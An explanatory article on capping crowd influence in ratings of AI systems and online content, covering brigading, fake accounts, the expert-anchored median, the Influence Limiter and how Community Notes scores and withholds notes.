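# Capping crowd influence when aggregating human judgments about AI systems

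## What a cap on crowd influence is

An influence cap is a rule that limits how far people's ratings can change a result. Websites, AI companies and scientific conferences need such rules when they combine a crowd's judgments into one score, ranking or decision. A crowd here means a large group of mostly unvetted raters or voters. The cap protects the result from dishonest or organised raters, but it also limits honest raters who are right, which causes most of the difficulty in designing one.

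Crowds judge AI systems at several points. Visitors to Arena, a public website, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a leaderboard. Paid raters compare model outputs, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, whose scores then guide the training of the AI system. Chatbot users rate replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Researchers review one another's papers for AI conferences. Many of these settings also have an expert judgment, meaning a score or decision by specialists, editors or staff, which the crowd may change or replace.

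Raters disagree, but there is only one decision to make, so someone has to combine their judgments. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, gives the example of training a language model, where annotators differ over which of two replies is better but the developer has one model to train. Another reason is volume, since no specialist can score everything and often the crowd cannot either. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, point out that on a large platform some items will have no honest ratings, and a single malicious voter can set the score of such an item.

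### Brigading, fake accounts and strategic voting

In brigading, many real people coordinate their ratings of something to raise or lower its score. For example, several hundred forum members who dislike an AI company might give its new model the lowest rating on the same evening. In a fake-account attack, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack, one person rates through many identities. An employee of a start-up might, for instance, vote for the start-up's model from 200 accounts.

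Strategic voting needs only one person and one account. The rater misreports their opinion to move the result closer to what they want. Suppose nine raters have given a model an average score of 50, and a tenth thinks it deserves 70. An honest rating of 70 would raise the average to 52, but a rating of 100 would raise it to 55, which is closer to 70.

These threats can overlap, but they call for different defences. Identity checks stop fake accounts but not a brigade, whose members are all real people. A rule that removes the incentive to exaggerate doesn't stop a brigade either, if its members sincerely want the score to be zero.

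Raters also make honest errors. *Aggregation* distinguishes annotators whose labels get worse over a long session from those who label strategically because they expect to gain. Allouah and colleagues add that reviewers differ in style. Some are harsh with everyone, and junior reviewers may avoid strong verdicts. Errors like these go in different directions, so they partly cancel in a large crowd, although a bias that all the raters share does not. Organised ratings all push the result the same way, so their effect grows with their number. A rating of 0 looks the same whether it came from malice, fatigue or a considered opinion. A cap is useful because it works without knowing the motive, but for the same reason it also limits honest raters.

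### Where the limit can sit

The earliest limit a system can set is on who may rate. Tournesol, a website whose users compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely, sets limits at this stage and others. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes its scoring system. Tournesol trusts an account if its email address comes from a domain where nobody can easily open many addresses, such as who.int but not proton.me. Trusted users can vouch for others, but under Tournesol's settings, one user's vouches can add at most four times that user's own trust across the whole site, however many accounts the user vouches for.

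A site can also limit how many ratings each person can submit, for example one per item or twenty a day. It can limit how much one rating weighs. Tournesol caps each user's trust at 1 and halves the weight of private ratings, because outsiders cannot audit them. A site can also limit how far all the ratings together may move an expert judgment. Or it can leave the ratings alone and let someone else, such as an editor or a company's staff, review the crowd's result and overrule it. The crowd then has only as much influence as the reviewers allow, and outsiders may find it hard to tell how much.

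Two of these limits apply to the calculation that combines the ratings. A per-rater cap limits how far any one rater can move the result, and a total cap limits how far all raters together can move it away from the expert judgment. Limits on who can rate and on the number of ratings matter to both, because a per-rater cap means little if one person can register as several raters.

### Mean, median and expert-anchored median

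When raters give scores from 0 to 100, a rater's influence on the plain mean grows with how extreme their score is. The Victorian statistician Francis Galton objected to this in 1907. Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* recounts that he had in mind juries that assess damages and committees that settle on a sum of money, where each member ought to have equal authority. Its chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes his objection that the average instead gives "a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". Galton preferred the median, the middle score when all the scores are in order. A majority would consider any other value too high or too low.

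When the median is 80, a score of 100 affects it no more than a score of 81 does. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes each voter as pulling the result towards their own score with one unit of force, so that the result settles where the pulls balance.

Equal force still leaves room for large swings. If thirty raters give 40 and thirty give 80, the next rater decides which of the two becomes the median. And the median fails outright once dishonest raters outnumber honest ones on an item. Allouah and colleagues prove that neither the mean nor the median has any fixed limit on what one voter can do. (On a scale with a top and a bottom, one rater among a thousand can shift the mean by at most a tenth of a point, but the first rater to arrive sets the whole score.)

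Their remedy is to tie the median to an anchor. In their paper the anchor is zero; putting an expert score there instead only shifts the scale. Call the expert score e, the raters' scores x₁, x₂ and so on, and choose as the result the number z that makes this quantity smallest:

(z − e)² / (2L) + Σ |z − xᵢ|

The sum on the right is the total distance from z to all the ratings, and minimising it alone gives the ordinary median. The term on the left acts like a spring that holds z near the expert score e, and a larger L makes the spring looser. As L grows without bound, the result approaches the ordinary median, and as L shrinks to zero, it approaches e.

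The cap follows from the slopes of the two terms. Move z up a little. The total distance to the ratings grows by one unit per point for each rater below z and shrinks by one for each rater above, while the spring term grows at the rate (z − e)/L. At the minimum these cancel, which gives

z = e + L × (raters above z − raters below z)

unless z comes to rest exactly on somebody's rating, in which case the raters at that spot absorb the difference. Now one more person votes and adds a pull of one unit. The spring's force changes by 1/L for every point that z moves, so a move of L points is enough to balance the new pull. The other raters can only shorten the trip, because once z passes someone's score, that person starts to pull it back. One newcomer therefore moves the result by at most L, whatever score they give. It follows that F malicious voters can move it by at most F × L. A rater who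 switches an existing vote from one side to the other can move it by up to 2L, since the switch removes one pull and adds its opposite.

### A worked example

For example, specialists have scored a model at 60, and the designer has set L at 0.1. Thirty honest raters then give it 80. All thirty scores are above the result, so it rises to 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 63. If fifty brigaders then give it 0, thirty raters pull the result up and fifty pull it down, so it falls five points to 60 − 0.1 × 20 = 58. The brigade would lower the plain mean of the crowd's scores from 80 to 30, and the plain median from 80 to 0.

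| Ratings | Mean | Median | Expert-anchored median (e = 60, L = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 at 80 | 80 | 80 | 63 |
| 30 at 80, 50 at 0 | 30 | 0 | 58 |
| 200 at 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 200 at 80, 50 at 0 | 64 | 80 | 75 |
| 30 at 80, 630 at 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose now that 80 was the correct score. The specialists were 20 points too low, and the thirty people who knew it together moved the score by three points. Reaching 80 takes 200 honest raters, or 250 if the brigade is also present. This is lost signal, meaning correct information from honest raters that a cap discards or delays. With a larger L, fewer honest raters are needed to correct the score, but fewer attackers are needed to distort it. At L = 1, twenty honest raters can bring the score to 80, but the fifty brigaders can then drag it down to 30.

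In the fourth row of the table, the plain median beats the anchored one. As long as honest raters who agree are in the majority, the brigade does not affect the median, and the anchor only adds the specialists' error. The anchor is worth having on items where attackers may outnumber honest raters, usually those that few people have rated.

The cap's effect on accuracy depends on the crowd. Allouah and colleagues simulated 150 voters and 300 items, using a fuller system that also puts harsh and lenient raters on a common scale. Compared with no limit, L = 0.1 lowered accuracy only slightly when there were no attackers and did clearly better when there were. The test conditions favored the cap, though, because all the honest voters shared the same underlying preferences and no mistaken expert held the scores down. The proof behind the system also requires a number of raters per item that grows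 in proportion to 1/L, so halving L doubles the number of raters required.

### Moulin's theorem

A per-rater cap makes exaggeration less rewarding, while a strategyproof rule ensures that no rater can gain by misreporting. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) restates the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows why strategyproof rules are generally unavailable. When there are three or more possible outcomes, any of them can win, and voters may have any preferences, the only strategyproof rule is one that lets a single voter dictate the outcome.

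When raters give scores on a line, a rule can treat them all alike and still be strategyproof if each rater has a single ideal point and likes the result less the further it moves from that point in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. In 1980, Hervé Moulin showed that any strategyproof rule that treats raters alike and asks only for their ideal points is equivalent to taking the median of those points and a fixed set of extra votes, called phantoms.

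With a median, a rater cannot gain by misreporting. Suppose a rater's ideal is 70 and the result is 50. An honest report of 70 already counts as a vote above the result, and a report of 100 would count the same. Only a report below 50 could change the result, and that would move it further from 70. The phantoms don't affect this, since no rater can move them. According to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey of the field, raters who coordinate their misreports cannot gain either.

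The expert-anchored median belongs to this family. For n raters, it equals a median with n + 1 phantoms, spaced 2L apart and centred on e. In the worked example with thirty raters, the 31 phantoms lie between 57 and 63, and no set of thirty votes can move the median outside that range. A rater who thinks the right value is 80 therefore has the same effect on the result by reporting 80 as by reporting 100.

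Moulin's rules with n − 1 phantoms are Pareto optimal, which means that they never produce a result when every rater would prefer some other one. If all thirty raters want 80, the result is 80. The expert-anchored median has two more phantoms and is not Pareto optimal. In the same case, its result is 63. Any rule that uses only the votes and can resist thirty brigaders who agree with one another must also resist thirty honest people who do.

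Strategyproofness and capping are separate properties. A median rule with fifty phantom votes at 60 is strategyproof, but two raters can move its score by twenty points. With 49 real votes at 80 the median is 60, and with 51 it is 80.

The theorem also protects against less than its name suggests. A strategyproof rule elicits the score raters would like to see, which for a fan or a rival may have little to do with how good they think the model is. A brigader who wants the score to be 0 and votes 0 has not misreported anything. The theorem also takes the number of voters as given, so it does not cover a person who adds votes through fake accounts. Finally, it applies only when votes lie on a single scale. When raters score several qualities at once, the natural extension of the median is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the votes, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues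 show that it is not strategyproof. Some proposals for training from human feedback still apply one-dimensional medians to labelers' reward estimates.

### Fake accounts and the total cap

A per-rater cap is in practice a per-account cap. With L at 0.1, ten accounts can move the score by one point, and 630 accounts at 0 can take the score in the worked example from 63 to 0. The cap forces an attacker to use more accounts, which gives little protection where accounts cost almost nothing. Lowering L increases the number of accounts an attacker needs, but it also increases the number of honest raters needed to move the score.

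A total cap fixes this problem. If the result must stay within five points of the expert score, the 630 accounts can bring it down to 55, but a million more can't lower it further. However, the 200 honest raters who would have raised it to 80 can now only raise it to 65, however many others join them. The per-rater cap only delayed their correction, while the total cap permanently withholds 15 points of it. A site that sets a total cap of five points is assuming that the specialists are rarely wrong by more than five, and if it were sure of that, it would have little reason to ask the crowd.

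In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) worked out how much any rule can achieve if it cannot tell fake voters from real ones. They build on Shapiro and Talmon's *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), in which the status quo is always an option on the ballot. Their rule adds phantom votes for the status quo, in proportion to the number of people who vote, and then takes the majority or the median. They want the rule to satisfy two conditions, safety and liveness. Safety means the result always lies between the status quo and what the honest voters would have chosen by themselves. Liveness means the honest voters who turn out can still bring about any result, even if every fake vote opposes them.

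Let σ be the share of fake voters in the whole electorate and μ the share of honest people who do not vote. The rule can deliver both properties only if 3σ + 2μ < 1, and Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule does better. If everyone votes, the rule tolerates a fake share of just under a third. If a tenth of the electorate is fake, the abstainers must stay below 35%. Once half the electorate abstains, no rule can guarantee both properties, even with no fakes. This condition is hard to meet online. The paper cites a 2006 vote on a city budget in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of some 64,000 eligible people took part. The condition weakens to 3σ + μ < 1 if those who vote are a random sample of the honest population, but people who bother to rate an AI model are unlikely to be a random sample.

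Getting past this limit requires learning something about who the raters are. One method makes accounts earn their influence by being right, which allows provable limits on what fake accounts can do. Tournesol instead uses email checks and vouches to decide which accounts to trust, then caps the total extra weight given to the rest. Hoang and colleagues explain that on any one video, this extra weight cannot exceed 2 plus a tenth of the trusted raters' combined weight. With thirty fully trusted raters, the cap is 5, so fifty unknown accounts would get a weight of 0.1 each, and five thousand would get 0.001 each.

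With this limit, and with the thirty honest raters in the worked example as the trusted ones, the brigade lowers the score from 63 to 62.5, whether it has fifty accounts or fifty thousand. But the same 5-unit limit applies to honest newcomers, so 200 of them with the right answer would together count for as much as five trusted raters.

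## The Influence Limiter: raters earn influence by being right

Tournesol decides how far to trust an account without checking whether its past ratings were good. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) describes an algorithm that does check, the Influence Limiter, which Resnick and Sami first published in 2007. Under this algorithm, a new account has almost no effect on the result, and it gains influence whenever one of its ratings makes the result more accurate.

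Resnick and Sami designed the Influence Limiter for recommender systems, which use people's past ratings to predict what somebody else will like. Sellers and pranksters both have reasons to manipulate these predictions. They mention a side market in votes on the news site Digg, where people paid to have their articles rated highly. Van Roy and Yan describe how manipulators got Amazon to recommend a sex manual for gay men to customers who had looked at a Christian evangelist's spiritual guide.

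### How a rating earns influence

The algorithm makes predictions for one target user at a time, or for a group of users who all receive the same recommendations. The recommender starts with a prediction about an item, such as a 50% chance that the target will like it. Raters then arrive one after another, and each rating changes the prediction. Later the target tries the item and rates it too. The system can then check whether each rater moved the prediction closer to the target's rating.

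The idea comes from prediction markets, where traders profit by moving a price towards the eventual outcome. Since only the change counts, a rater who repeats what trusted raters have already said hardly moves the prediction and earns little influence.

Let p be the prediction just before somebody's rating, and q the prediction the recommender would make if it took that rating fully into account. The limiter moves only part of the way from p to q:

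new prediction = p + β(q − p), where β = min(1, R)

R is the rater's reputation, and every account starts with R = c/n, a small allowance that the designer chooses. Once the target has rated the item, the system updates the reputation:

new R = R + β × (error of p − error of q)

The error is a number from 0 to 1, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for "liked it" and 0 for "didn't". R rises when a rating reduces the error and falls when a rating increases it. The bracket is never below −1, so a bad rating lowers R by at most β. Since β is never more than R, reputation cannot go negative. The most harm a rater can do on the next item equals the net good they have done so far, plus c/n.

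The update penalizes raters for a fraction β of the harm that q would have done, even though the prediction moved only part of the way to q. With squared error this works in the system's favour, because the harm from a partial move is never greater than the penalty.

### What (n, c)-robust means

Resnick and Sami call a recommender (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n fake identities cannot cause more than c of immediate damage, summed over all items. The Influence Limiter meets this definition because no account can do more net harm than its starting allowance of c/n, so n accounts together can do no more than c. With c = 1, the attacker can do no more total damage than turning one perfect prediction into a completely wrong one. The proof needs no assumption about how many raters are honest.

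The guarantee limits the total damage across all items, so attackers can still distort the prediction for a single item. If c = 1 and n = 1,000, a thousand new accounts that all rate down a good item can push its prediction from 50% to about 18%, using a little over half of their combined allowance. An attacker could also rate honestly for months and then use the accumulated influence on one item. The bound still holds because the earlier ratings helped, but it counts all items as equally important. A vendor could therefore give sound advice on a hundred films, then mislead the target about the vendor's own film, and stay within the limit. Resnick and Sami accepted this in exchange for letting good raters gain influence. A fixed limit on every item, like the per-rater cap in the expert-anchored median, would permanently restrict even an excellent rater.

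Raters who want influence do best by being honest. Suppose the current prediction is a 50% chance that the target will like an item, but a rater believes the chance is 70%. If the rater is right, the expected squared error is 0.25 at the current prediction. Moving the prediction to 70% lowers the expected error to 0.21, so the rater's reputation grows on average. Exaggerating to 100% raises the expected error to 0.30, so the rater's reputation shrinks on average. A strategyproof median gives raters no such incentive to predict well. The incentive doesn't deter an attacker who wants damage more than influence, but the bound of c still limits the damage.

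### How long a good newcomer waits

Suppose the prediction for every item starts at 50% and a newcomer's ratings would always move it all the way to the truth. Each rating would cut the squared error from 0.25 to 0, which multiplies the newcomer's reputation by 1.25. With c = 1, reputation grows from 1/n to full influence in 31 ratings if n is a thousand, and in 62 if n is a million.

| Correct ratings so far | Influence (n = 1,000) | Prediction after the next rating, if the target likes the item (n = 1,000) | Influence (n = 1,000,000) |
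|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50.05% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 50.5% | 0.0009% |
| 20 | 8.7% | 54.3% | 0.009% |
| 30 | 81% | 90% | 0.08% |
| 31 | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 62 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newcomer gains most of its influence at the end. After twenty correct ratings in a row, it can still move a prediction by only about four points. Over the first 31 items, unlimited ratings would have removed 7.75 units of squared error, but the limiter prevents about 6.2 units of that reduction. With n at a million, it prevents about 13.9 units of reduction before the newcomer reaches full influence. Protecting against a thousand times as many fake accounts therefore a little more than doubles the loss.

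Real raters make mistakes, so they take much longer to reach full influence. In this example, one confident wrong rating cuts a rater's reputation to a quarter, and it takes seven correct ratings to make up for it. A rater who is right 70% of the time, and whose ratings move the prediction only to 70% or 30%, would typically need about 320 ratings to reach full influence with n at a thousand, and about 640 with n at a million. Such a rater is informative, but few people rate even 320 items.

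### Why the loss is unavoidable

In general, the Influence Limiter discards O(log(n/c)) of information from each honest rater across everything they rate, meaning that the total loss grows no faster than the logarithm of n/c. Resnick and Sami (2008) prove in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* that any (n, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each honest rater that also grows like log(n/c). The two bounds differ only by a constant factor.

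The proof uses attackers who rate at random. If a thousand fake accounts flip coins, about one of them will get its first ten ratings right, and among a million accounts about one will get its first twenty right. An honest expert with a perfect record then looks the same as the luckiest guesser. A system that gave influence to the expert would have to give the same influence to the guesser, even though the guesser's next rating is as likely to do harm as good. So the system has to wait, and each doubling of the number of guessers adds about one rating to the streak an expert needs to stand out.

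It follows that no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts. As n grows without bound, so does the record a newcomer needs, until the system has to ignore every genuine rater. A recommender that discards all ratings is perfectly secure, as Resnick and Sami note, but its recommendations are useless.

*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009), a later system, still needs a limit on fake accounts, even though the paper describes it as a defence against "an unlimited number of sybil identities over time". Its number of bad recommendations grows with the logarithm of M, the largest number of fake accounts that vote on any one item. To limit M, Yu and colleagues propose making every voter's computer solve a one-minute puzzle each week once an item has too many votes. Casting ten billion fake votes on an item would then take a network of a million hijacked computers.

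DSybil also benefits from how honest people vote. On sites like Digg, a few very active users together vote for most of the good items, so each user has to learn to trust only a few others. Once a user gets enough good advice from them, the system stops raising anyone's trust, so fake accounts can't build a reputation by agreeing with everyone else. Yu and colleagues tested this on a year of Digg data with simulated attacks. With ten billion fake voters per item and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12% of recommendations were bad, or 4% for someone who had already used the system for a month when the attack began. These results apply to items that are simply good or bad, and to users who want some good items rather than a complete ranking.

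The designer of an Influence Limiter has to choose n before knowing who will attack. If the attacker has ten times as many accounts as assumed, the bound on the damage is ten times as high. AI agents make n harder to guess. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, also starts newcomers at a minimum weight and lets them earn more once others have approved their contributions. Each extra identity adds only that minimum, but an attacker with enough cheap agents can still outweigh the legitimate ones, and a waiting period does little to stop a patient attacker.

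### Extensions and tests

The Influence Limiter works only if the same raters return repeatedly, because each has to build a record with the target. On a very large site, two strangers may meet only once. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, removes this requirement by having honest users pool what they learn, even though nobody knows in advance who is honest. This protection is weaker than the Influence Limiter's, which permanently limits an account's total damage to c/n. Over k interactions per user, each dishonest user can reduce honest users' payoffs by an amount that grows like k^(2/3). Christiano also proves that no protocol for this setting can reduce that growth below √k. For a thousand interactions, k^(2/3) is 100 and √k is roughly 32, in units of the largest possible payoff and ignoring constant factors.

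A social network can tighten the bound. In *Manipulation-resistant online learning*, Christiano (2017) bounds the extra loss per user using the share of honest users' contacts who are manipulative, instead of the share of all users. The loss grows with the square root of that share, so if a quarter of all accounts are manipulative but only 1% of honest users' contacts are, the bound is five times lower. It can then be informative even when each user makes only one decision.

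Tests of the idea are few and indirect. Prawesh and Padmanabhan (2012), in *Analysis of Probabilistic News Recommender Systems*, simulated a "most popular" list of ten articles and adapted the limiter to discount clicks that arrived suspiciously fast. It worked well when a manipulator added 50 fake clicks to an article that had just missed the list, but it could miss 10 fake clicks. Their version tracks articles instead of raters and never checks a prediction against anyone's later opinion, so it tests the general approach more than Resnick and Sami's guarantee. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) proposes a design that also makes newcomers earn their way in, but its simulations omit that part and use no parameters calibrated on real data.

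### Harm that shows up later

The limiter scores a rater only on the immediate change in the prediction. A rating that does no immediate harm can still cause the recommender to misinterpret later ratings, and the raters who submit those are then penalized. The bound of c does not cover this damage. Traders in prediction markets sometimes try something similar, but they have to guess how other traders will react, which makes it difficult. Resnick and Sami consider the threat more serious in recommender systems, which usually run a well-known algorithm whose responses an attacker can work out in advance.

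Later work on forecasting deals with a related problem, forecasters who misreport now to gain influence later. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) gives an update rule that resembles the limiter's. It raises a forecaster's weight when their error is below the group's weighted average and lowers it when their error is above. Honest reporting maximises a forecaster's weight in the next round, and over T rounds the system's total error exceeds that of the best of K forecasters by at most 2√(T ln K). *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) shows that a rule is truthful for forecasters who care about many future rounds if it is truthful for a forecaster who cares about only one of them, whichever one that is. These rules are designed for forecasters who want influence, so they don't cover an attacker who would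 gladly give it up to mislead later predictions.

### When nobody learns the right answer

The method depends on finding out afterwards which raters were right. In a recommender system, the target's own rating shows this, but only for items the target tries. If an attack makes a good film look bad, the target may never watch it, and the attackers then lose no influence. Resnick and Sami list this selection bias among the problems still to solve.

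Many judgments about AI can't be checked against a later outcome. Tests can show whether a model's code works, but no later event will show which of two condolence letters was better. A company could treat its own specialists' verdicts as the truth, but raters would then earn influence by predicting the specialists. Raters who were right when the specialists were wrong would lose influence, even though the company most needs to hear from them.

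*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes a way to score raters without ground truth. The method uses each person's rating to predict another rater's report, then rewards the first person based on the prediction's accuracy. If everyone else is honest, nobody gains by lying. But members of a brigade can coordinate their ratings, and if they make up most of the raters, the method would reward them for agreeing with one another.

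## Community Notes: how notes are scored and which good notes stay hidden

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, relies on bridging, in which a note succeeds if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. It uses this method because it has no later outcome to check its raters against.

Volunteers write short notes, normally with a source, about posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". An algorithm combines the ratings, and if a note scores high enough, X shows it to everyone under the post. Editors don't decide which notes appear. X, then called Twitter, began the programme in the United States in 2021 under the name Birdwatch and later extended it worldwide. New contributors can only rate notes until their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict, after which they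 may also write them (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025, *Community Notes*). They earn this right by agreeing with the crowd's eventual verdict, whereas the Influence Limiter's raters have to predict somebody's actual opinion.

Other platforms have copied the idea. *The trust-consensus paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) recounts that Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its professional fact-checkers in the United States with user-written notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta built its system on X's open-source algorithm. YouTube has piloted similar features, and TikTok has added user-written notes while keeping its fact-checkers.

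### The scoring model

The algorithm converts the three possible ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0. It then searches for the set of numbers that best predicts all the ratings through one formula:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

Here u is the rater and n is the note. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) explain the terms in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*. The constant μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is the rater's leniency. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's score is i_n, the helpfulness that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains.

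The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from the ratings alone, by finding the division that best explains who likes which notes. This division could be about anything, but it is usually political. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the inferred scale with independent estimates of users' politics in 13 countries and found that it captured the main political divide in each.

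The formula can be drawn as a graph with one point for each person who rated the note. The horizontal axis shows the rater's viewpoint, and the vertical axis shows how much higher or lower they rated the note than their usual rating. The model fits a straight line to these points. The slope of the line is f_n, and its height at the centre is i_n.

Suppose that every rater would give an average note 0.5, and that half of them are at −1 on the scale and half at +1. If both sides give a note 1, the line is flat and i_n is 0.5. If the right gives it 1 and the left gives it 0, the line slopes upwards and crosses the centre at zero, so i_n is 0 and f_n is 0.5. Adding a thousand raters on the right who also give the note 1 would not raise i_n, because the line already passes through their ratings.

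If the left doesn't rate the note, many lines fit the ratings equally well. The algorithm chooses between them by penalising large values, with a penalty five times as heavy on i_n as on f_n (0.15 against 0.03, each multiplied by the square of the value). It therefore attributes most of the praise to viewpoint. In the example, i_n and f_n must add up to 0.5, and the penalty is smallest when f_n is five times as large as i_n. The score can then never exceed 0.083, however many people on the right praise the note. If the same raters were at 0.5 instead of 1, nearer the centre, the limit would be 0.22.

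Community Notes caps the influence of any group whose members all lean the same way, whatever its size, but lets a crowd from both sides move the score freely. This differs from a per-rater cap, which lets a large enough group set the result, and from a total cap, which restrains even a unanimous crowd.

### The threshold and the nine ratings of zero

According to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X publishes a note when i_n is at least 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5. The note must also pass other checks, such as having a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. The system recalculates scores every hour, using about three million notes and 1.5 million raters. X usually locks a note's status two weeks after the note is created. These rules apply to the main model, Core. X also runs variants for regions where the programme is new, for languages other than English and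 for certain topics. In late 2025 it added another model, the Gaussian scorer, which allows notes to be published with fewer ratings.

The penalty on i_n also holds back notes that few people have rated. Take a note with k ratings and subtract from each one everything the formula explains without i_n. Call the average of what is left r̄. Without the penalty, the note's score would simply be r̄. With it, Laprevotte calculates, the score is

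i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

which is the average the note would have if about nine more people had rated it and each had contributed zero. The expert-anchored median works in a similar way, with a spring that holds the result near an expert's score. In Community Notes the anchor is zero, so X shows nothing until enough raters have pulled the score away from it. To reach 0.40, a note needs

r̄ ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k)

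| Ratings (k) | Average support needed (r̄) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 0.41 |

These averages are harder to reach than they look, because r̄ measures how far ratings exceed the model's predictions. If the model predicts a rating of 0.5 and the rater gives 1, the rating contributes only 0.5. If all of a note's ratings are like this, the note needs 36 "helpful" ratings before X will publish it.

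The penalty is useful because a handful of ratings is a noisy sample, and a few friends of the author could otherwise get a note published. But it also means that a good note few people have seen is scored like a mediocre one many have seen.

### How support can lower a note's score

One more favourable rating can push a note's score below the 0.40 it needs to be shown. Suppose ten ratings have given a note an r̄ of 0.76, which puts its score just above 0.40. Then a lenient rater, for whom the model predicts a rating of 0.8, marks the note as helpful. This rating contributes only 0.2, so the total support rises from 7.6 to 7.8 while the divisor rises from 18.97 to 19.97. The score falls to 0.39, although the new rater liked the note more than the model predicted. As Laprevotte points out, the support a note needs grows by 0.40 with every rating, so any favourable rating that contributes less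 than that counts against it.

A rater's viewpoint can have the same effect. Suppose a note's supporters lean moderately right, and then someone much further right likes it even more. On the graph, the new point lifts the right end of the line and makes it steeper, which can lower the line at the centre. The algorithm treats praise that increases with a rater's leaning as a sign of partisanship, so an enthusiastic partisan can make the earlier, milder praise count for less.

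### How many good notes stay hidden

X publishes about 9% of the notes people write. Many notes are wrong, duplicate another note or correct a joke, so the low rate alone doesn't show how many good notes are lost. But the crowd seldom rejects unpublished notes. Among notes written up to March 2025 that called a post misleading, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 12% had reached "helpful" status, 3% had reached "not helpful" and 85% had no verdict.

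Laprevotte estimated how many undecided notes need only more ratings to be published. He refitted the Core model and selected 529,847 notes that met all its main requirements except the minimum score of 0.40. For 33.7% of them, the average support was already above 0.40, so more ratings of the same kind would have been enough to publish them. Of the held-back notes that were at least 180 days old, 44% had received no further ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69% had received none after the third. The penalty is supposed to delay a well-liked note only until more people have rated it, but ratings usually stop within days, so the delay usually becomes permanent.

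Not all of these notes deserved to appear. An average of eight ratings can be high by luck, and some of the averages would have fallen as more people rated the notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* by simulating notes whose true quality they knew. The algorithm still suppressed a substantial share of the helpful ones.

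Even the notes that X publishes tend to arrive late. In early 2025, the median published note appeared 4 hours and 47 minutes after it was submitted and more than 15 hours after the original post, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. Laprevotte cites research showing that a post has typically had about 80% of its engagement by the time a note appears.

In return, the published notes are good. Laprevotte also cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of the notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and others in which notes reduced the resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. So when a good note stays hidden, people go on sharing a post that they might otherwise have left alone.

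Publishing only one note in ten may also reduce the supply of notes, because most volunteers don't get the encouragement of seeing their notes published. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) compared people whose notes scored just above the publication threshold with people whose notes scored just below it, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. It found that getting a note published made people write more notes afterwards.

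### Notes on divisive subjects

More ratings cannot get a note shown if the two sides disagree about it. For each of four elections, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about the election with all notes from the same period, which ran from a month before the vote to a week after it.

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
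| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, X published 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, which are not partisan topics. Partisans may also write worse notes during a campaign, so the gap does not prove that the algorithm hid good election notes. In a small, direct check of quality, De la Fuente and colleagues read the 25 notes with the most ratings in their sample about the 2024 US elections. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two.

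An extreme example is a rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026. Posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update, and that this proved fraud. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traced the claim to the Associated Press's automated feed. The feed added votes for one group of candidates first and for the group that included Pratt a minute later, and someone took a screenshot between the two updates. Pratt received 21,870 votes across both updates, more than either main rival. The county's records were public, and a federal prosecutor appointed by the Trump administration called the claim false.

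DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the rumour. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the rumour, but X displayed none of those 51. They had plenty of ratings, and a university dashboard that separates notes with too few ratings from deadlocked ones classed nearly all of them as deadlocked.

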